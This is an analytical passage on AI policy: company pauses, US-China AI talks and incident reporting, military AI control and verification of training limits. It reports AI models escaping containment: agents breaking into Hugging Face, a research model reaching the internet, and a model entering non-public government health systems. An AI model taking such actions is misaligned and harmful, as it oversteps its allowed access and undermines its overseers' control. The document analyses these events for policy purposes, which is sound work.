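OpenAI stopped some of its work twice. On 18 August, about a month after the Hugging Face incident, it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards. It halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said in November that its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds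 of an order to halt.

Neither pause was part of an agreement with rivals. The training delay that Anthropic later announced began in November, so the two companies did not pause together. OpenAI had good private reasons to pause in September, because a company that cannot contain its own models risks its computers, its secrets and its reputation. Fixing that problem is worth a delay even if nobody else does the same, much as in the game of harmony. The pauses are therefore evidence that a developer will stop for eleven days when it is itself in danger, but they are less informative about whether it would let rivals gain on it to reduce a danger that everyone shares.

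Anthropic's steps come nearer to testing that. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law on frontier AI and announced several measures that the company was taking alone:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security research can still use it.
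- It has moved the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models, so that its safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, on top of dozens who had already moved.

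Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay in training. It lasts at least six weeks, which he considers a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice. Amodei would like the law to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer, at least at first. Anthropic's own wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it wants for everyone. Few companies have quantified how much more restraint they would accept if their competitors did the same. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

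Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small. If AI needs six more generations to pass beyond human control, a guess that Häggström considers optimistic, waiting 14 days after each one would add 84 days. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about the year or two that Amodei says could make a large difference. On these numbers, nearly all of the benefit Amodei hopes for depends on binding the others.

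Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally. This is part of a wider dispute over whether AI companies should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander opposes the idea, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, support it. Anthropic answers that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the world needs. Downes (2026) quotes this answer second-hand in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

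A company that stops alone gives up the prize but removes only the danger it adds, which may be very little if rivals would build the same thing a few months later. Raising awareness is therefore the more important half of the proposal, because a lone stop would have to change what rivals or governments do to make much difference, and nobody knows whether it would. But a company that gave up a trillion-dollar business out of fear would at least be harder to accuse of exaggerating the danger for profit.

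### Why a few executives do not simply agree

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk have all warned of grave dangers from AI. By Olson's reasoning, four people should find it much easier to pursue a common interest than an industry of hundreds would. They are rich, well connected and used to arranging very difficult things, so it is odd that they should be unable to act together on this.

The usual explanation for why AI companies don't pause is pressure from investors. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, believes each of the main chief executives wants to disarm, but that rivals would overtake any who did so alone and investors would remove them. Investors' power varies between companies. Hassabis runs part of a larger company and could be overruled, whereas an independent trust, rather than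 the investors, can elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Investors also did not obviously punish Anthropic's restraint, as its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. One morning's trading proves little, though, and a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the next product. Investor pressure is a much weaker reason not to pause jointly than not to pause alone, because if every company stopped, investors would have no faster rival to prefer, though they might still lose the growth they had paid for.

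Competition law is a more definite obstacle. An agreement between rivals to slow their products can look like a cartel, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A company can still stop alone, and the companies can jointly ask for an exemption, but an informal private agreement between four executives is legally risky. That risk also gives executives who would rather continue development a respectable reason not to seek an agreement.

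The executives also have reasons to distrust each other. Musk helped found OpenAI and later sued it, and Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Resident evaluators could partly make up for this lack of trust if every company admits them and lets them see training as well as finished models. Anthropic agreed to such an assessment by METR in October.

The company leaders' beliefs may matter most. Amodei fears a race but calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable". He expects great benefits from AI, thinks it can be built safely and does not want authoritarian states to build it first. He is looking for an agreement to slow down, and might turn down an agreement to stop even if the other three offered to sign. Hassabis, by contrast, said in January that he would back a pause if all other companies and countries paused.

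Amodei also believes that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front, because it can set an example that others copy to attract staff and customers. This resembles Tan's saviour premium, since a developer that trusts itself more than its rivals has more reason to stay ahead of them as the danger grows. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can still set an example from second place. By his account, Anthropic could therefore fall back a little without losing all of its influence.

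A government could remove the legal obstacle, and evaluators could reduce the distrust. A law binding all the companies would also protect a cautious executive from investors who prefer a faster company. These measures would help little if the executives disagree about how dangerous the next model is, or if each thinks their own model would be the safe one. A deal between four people in the United States and Britain would also leave out China's developers, who Amodei estimates are at most six to twelve months behind.

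## What the American and Chinese governments believe and do

Only governments could get China's developers to join a slowdown. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Their governments agreed to discuss the dangers of AI, but neither agreed to limit what its companies build.

### What researchers and the public think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) is the most detailed survey of experts. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and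 their median was 10%. The second number should have been lower, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the estimates are rough. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and they answered long before the systems of 2026 existed.

Even so, the estimates are close to the threshold of roughly 10% at which states prefer mutual restraint in the models of two equal states. A government that accepted these estimates could change its policy after a small change in its own estimate.

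Americans are worried about AI, though most polls ask about milder harms than extinction. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults that spring, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Most also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, polled 2,000 adults that autumn, and 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. All three polls came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

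Chinese respondents are much more positive about AI than Americans. When Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2024, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos cautions that its Chinese sample is richer, more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. People can also like AI products and still fear a future superintelligence. In April 2023, a Beijing research centre led by the scientist Zeng Yi asked 566 people about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. About 27% supported a pause of at least six months, while over 90% wanted safety and ethics rules for large models. That survey was small and is now old.

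There seems to be no published survey of senior officials in either country on this danger. Researchers have surveyed local officials in the United States, who expected more surveillance, misinformation and political division, and often felt unprepared to make decisions about AI. But local officials will not decide whether to race China. The evidence of what the decision-makers believe is mostly their public statements, which they also have other reasons to make.

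### What the leaders say

Xi has spoken about controlling AI for some time. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency systems. Parekh reports that in Washington in September 2026, Xi told Trump that the two largest powers were responsible for keeping AI under human control. He repeated the point in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

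That same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal's editors would be unlikely to print such a claim if the leadership thought it absurd, though the essay is not a leadership decision.

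There are two reasons for caution about these statements. First, when Chinese officials speak of keeping AI controllable, they may also mean political control over what chatbots tell people, or independence from foreign suppliers. Second, China is behind, so it loses little by calling for caution if nobody listens, and gains time to catch up if the leader slows down. Xi may well be sincere, but he would have reason to say much the same if he were not.

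Trump, however, has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general, so American officials can announce a dialogue on superintelligence without accepting that AI will far surpass people or that this would be dangerous.

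Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, leads the talks for the United States and speaks more about danger. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that the two countries needed to guard against shared risks and avoid misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later he argued that American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. This argument is close to Tan's saviour premium, because a government that fears its rival's AI more than its own has a reason to go faster.

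Both governments publicly acknowledge a danger, but neither has said how large it thinks the danger is or what it would give up to avoid it.

### The dialogue

The talks grew out of the May summit, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). Before they began, Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that the American side wanted to discuss working together to monitor cyberattacks directed by AI. The first meeting took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry mentioned it alongside tariffs and the trade truce, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

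A few days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for notifying each other of incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both place the next exchange in November.

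China seems to have wanted that exchange to settle details. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that September had been too rushed for specifics. It suggests that the two sides could next agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents each must report, how quickly and with what information, and what follows if one fails to report. Finally, it suggests bringing more countries into the discussion.

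The American list only partly overlapped with this. Bessent expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had written that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

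It is unclear whether the November exchange happened. On 17 November the two governments had not yet announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, Caixin published a commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), with a caption that still gave November as the date of the next round. Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The leaders did talk about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026) reports that Trump named superintelligence as an area for closer cooperation, along with farm products and energy. If officials also held a separate session that month, neither government seems to have published any result from it.

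### When would a state send a warning?

The incident channel is the most concrete measure the two governments have agreed on. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If an American model accidentally entered a Chinese ministry's computers in a similar way, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack, and a prompt warning through the channel could prevent a dangerous response.

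The governments have not said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that unless the governments agree on these points, a technical accident could still look like an attack.

Prudence should lead a state to report some accidents but not others. Suppose an AI model escapes and, if the state stays silent, there is a 5% chance that its rival discovers the escape and retaliates, causing 100 units of harm. The expected harm from silence is 5 units, so the state does better to warn its rival if the warning reveals secrets worth 2 units. But if the developer caught the model before it left the building, the chance of discovery and retaliation might be only 0.5%. The expected harm from silence would then be 0.5 units, and the state would say nothing. A warning channel between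 the two states would therefore carry reports of accidents the other side was likely to notice anyway, while near misses inside a laboratory would stay secret, even though they might teach both sides the most about where the danger begins.

A state's reputation for honesty could change this calculation, and so could a rule requiring both sides to report near misses. But neither side could easily tell whether the other was following the rule. Moscow, for example, hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak for thirteen years.

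### Keeping people in command of weapons

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. Xinhua's accounts of the meeting mention human control of AI but no agreement about weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

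In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more, since "major military actions" could include a conventional air campaign or a large cyberattack. However, both governments included the 2024 statement in their accounts.

Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that neither side would want to break such a rule. A military whose systems can escalate without permission endangers itself first, so it should want human control whatever its enemy does. The same goes for a crisis hotline. Of the four games, Amir is describing harmony. He contrasts these measures with a pause in AI development, which each side would abandon as soon as it suspected the other of cheating.

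The argument is strong for nuclear weapons, because avoiding an accidental war is worth a few minutes' delay. It is weaker for drone swarms, air defence and cyberattacks, where a side that waits for a person to approve each step may lose to one that doesn't. As machines get faster, human control could turn from a harmony game into a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would also have trouble proving that it was keeping its word, because an outside observer can't tell whether a person approved a drone's target.

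### Where the money goes

Costly steps are better evidence of a government's priorities than statements, and the costliest ones on both sides serve the race.

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, an AI Action Plan that described a race for global dominance and set out more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centres and less regulation. It also called for research on how to understand and control AI systems, and for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. A prudent government would choose this kind of safety spending in its own interest, and it diverts almost no resources from the race.

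The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, which costs American chipmakers revenue. In November 2026 the best chip China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. On 16 November, three days before the two countries' leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened the rules, which now also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked about the agreement, objected to closed and exclusive groups.

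China has responded by investing in AI. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, roughly $8 billion, and the following month Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud computing and AI. In August the government set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach 90% of the population or market by 2030. China has placed few orders for the H200 chip, which Bessent attributes to its effort to build its own. This effort slows Chinese companies now but makes the country harder to pressure later.

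The United States has also restrained one of its own companies at least once. Amir writes that in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and that the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone. Anthropic noted that the weakness behind the order could already be reproduced in rivals' systems. The episode shows that the US government can stop a leading developer quickly when it wants to, so the condition of control can hold. It is much weaker evidence of whether the government would accept a lasting disadvantage to protect everyone.

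| Step | What it costs | Whose AI it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks | Officials' time | Nobody's |
| Incident channel | Some secrecy, if a state uses it | Nobody's |
| Human control of major military actions | Little today, perhaps speed in battle later | Both sides' weapons, if they comply |
| American chip controls | Sales by American companies | China's |
| China's shift to its own chips | Computing power in the short term | China's, for now |
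| Suspension of Anthropic's models | Revenue of an American company | The United States', briefly |

A pact like the one Gauthier describes would require each country to give up an advantage in exchange for the other doing the same, but nothing in the table does. The two governments know how to make such exchanges, since they agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of imports from each other.

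### What inspectors could check today

A limit on AI development would have to apply to something each side could see, and large data centres are the easiest to see. If training a frontier model takes 10²⁷ operations and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the job takes about 29 million chip-days. With 300,000 chips, it would take a little over three months and draw roughly 400 megawatts, about as much as 350,000 American homes use. Satellites can spot the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines this requires. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to do the same job.

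That margin shrinks as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years the hidden site could do the job in about three and a half months. An agreement would have to lower its limits steadily, and states would have to account for more sites, including smaller ones.

Seeing a data centre also reveals little about what happens inside it. Chips that answer customers' questions look the same from outside as chips that train a new model or run thousands of AI agents doing AI research. To tell the difference, Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors an account of the training, and the inspectors would rerun parts of it to check whether the results matched the snapshots. Inspectors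 would also need to track who owned the chips, so that nobody could train a model on unregistered ones. No rival states use such a system, and it would need chips that a government could not secretly alter even with physical possession of them.

Software that confirms a chip's location is closer to practical use, and the AI Action Plan supported exploring it. But it would not identify who was using the chip remotely from another country. The new American rules on overseas data centres are meant to address that problem.

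Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so American researchers can test them for dangerous abilities without a treaty, and the US government has done so. American companies mostly keep their models private, and Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from using its services. China therefore has less assurance about American models than the United States has about published Chinese ones. Neither government can examine models the other country has not released. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has suggested that the two governments start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

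Today each side could probably detect an enormous new training site, but could not confirm that existing sites were keeping to a limit on training or automated research. A ban on building larger data centres would be much easier to verify than a limit on the pace of AI progress, but it would do less to slow progress that comes from better methods.

### Britain's proposal

Most countries share the danger from AI and have almost no chance of winning the race. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to reach a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and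 incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

Britain has a clearer self-interest in restraint than the United States does. It has less than 1% of the world's people, but its share of the gains from the race would also be tiny, because its best-known AI developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Its own interest is therefore close to the world's. Dozens of other countries are in the same position and can want the compact out of self-interest alone.

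Middle powers have little leverage to make the United States and China agree. The G20 works by consensus, and the United States has already asked it to leave AI alone. Amir thinks that middle powers can still propose neutral wording that the two rivals could accept without seeming to give in to each other. Britain did this at Bletchley Park in 2023, where both countries signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, though it didn't bind either to do anything. A few smaller states also control important supplies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and companies in Taiwan and South Korea make most of those chips and their memory. If those governments made supplies depend on safety rules, they could make it harder to refuse the rules, as the trade ban in the ozone treaty did. However, they depend on American protection,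 so they would be unlikely to try this against the United States.

Britain's conduct also matters to the countries it hopes to persuade. It joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A parliamentary committee called in September 2026 for a British law on AI, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A country with little chance of winning the race loses little by regulating first, so waiting for others makes Britain look less committed than its interests would suggest.

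### Emerging prudence or cover for a race

The hopeful reading is that the two governments are beginning to act on a danger they share. After the May summit, scholars at Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Within six months the two governments had held a first dialogue and agreed to warn each other of accidents, despite their dispute over chips. Starting with easy steps is sensible when trust is low, and it follows Jervis's advice to split a large bargain into small ones. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group similarly said that quick results on farm trade could build trust for harder subjects (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

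On the other reading, both governments intend to win the race and use the talks to manage its politics. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the May summit had left strategic competition unchanged. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the three leaders reached no new agreement on advanced technology at their separate meeting in Shenzhen. Dialogue can even help a government compete. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that shortly before the May summit, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI on an "industrial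 scale".

More meetings and friendly statements would do little to decide between these readings, because both make them likely. Suppose someone thinks the readings equally likely, and puts the probability of another round of talks at 90% if prudence is emerging and 70% if the talks are a cover. Another round should raise their confidence that prudence is emerging only from 50% to 56%. It would be stronger evidence if a government used the channel to report a serious accident that its rival would not have discovered. If they gave such a report a probability of 30% under the hopeful reading and 3% under the other, it should raise their confidence from 50% to 91%.

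Several other steps would be equally hard to explain as cover. Either government could accept a limit that slowed its best developer, provided the other did the same. The United States could offer chips in exchange for inspections, or China could let foreign evaluators test a model before release. Both could pay for joint work on verification, which is useful only to states that might want an agreement. Signs of a race would include a new military programme for superintelligence and an accident that one side hid and the other discovered.

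Any understanding between Trump and Xi also depends on the two men staying in power. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, the two countries would never have a problem. Jervis's worry about a new leader who wants something else applies here, since Trump's term ends in January 2029 and no institution yet exists to continue the dialogue. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce is set to expire on 10 January. The incident channel will have its first real obligation if officials at the summit announce which accidents each side must report and how soon.
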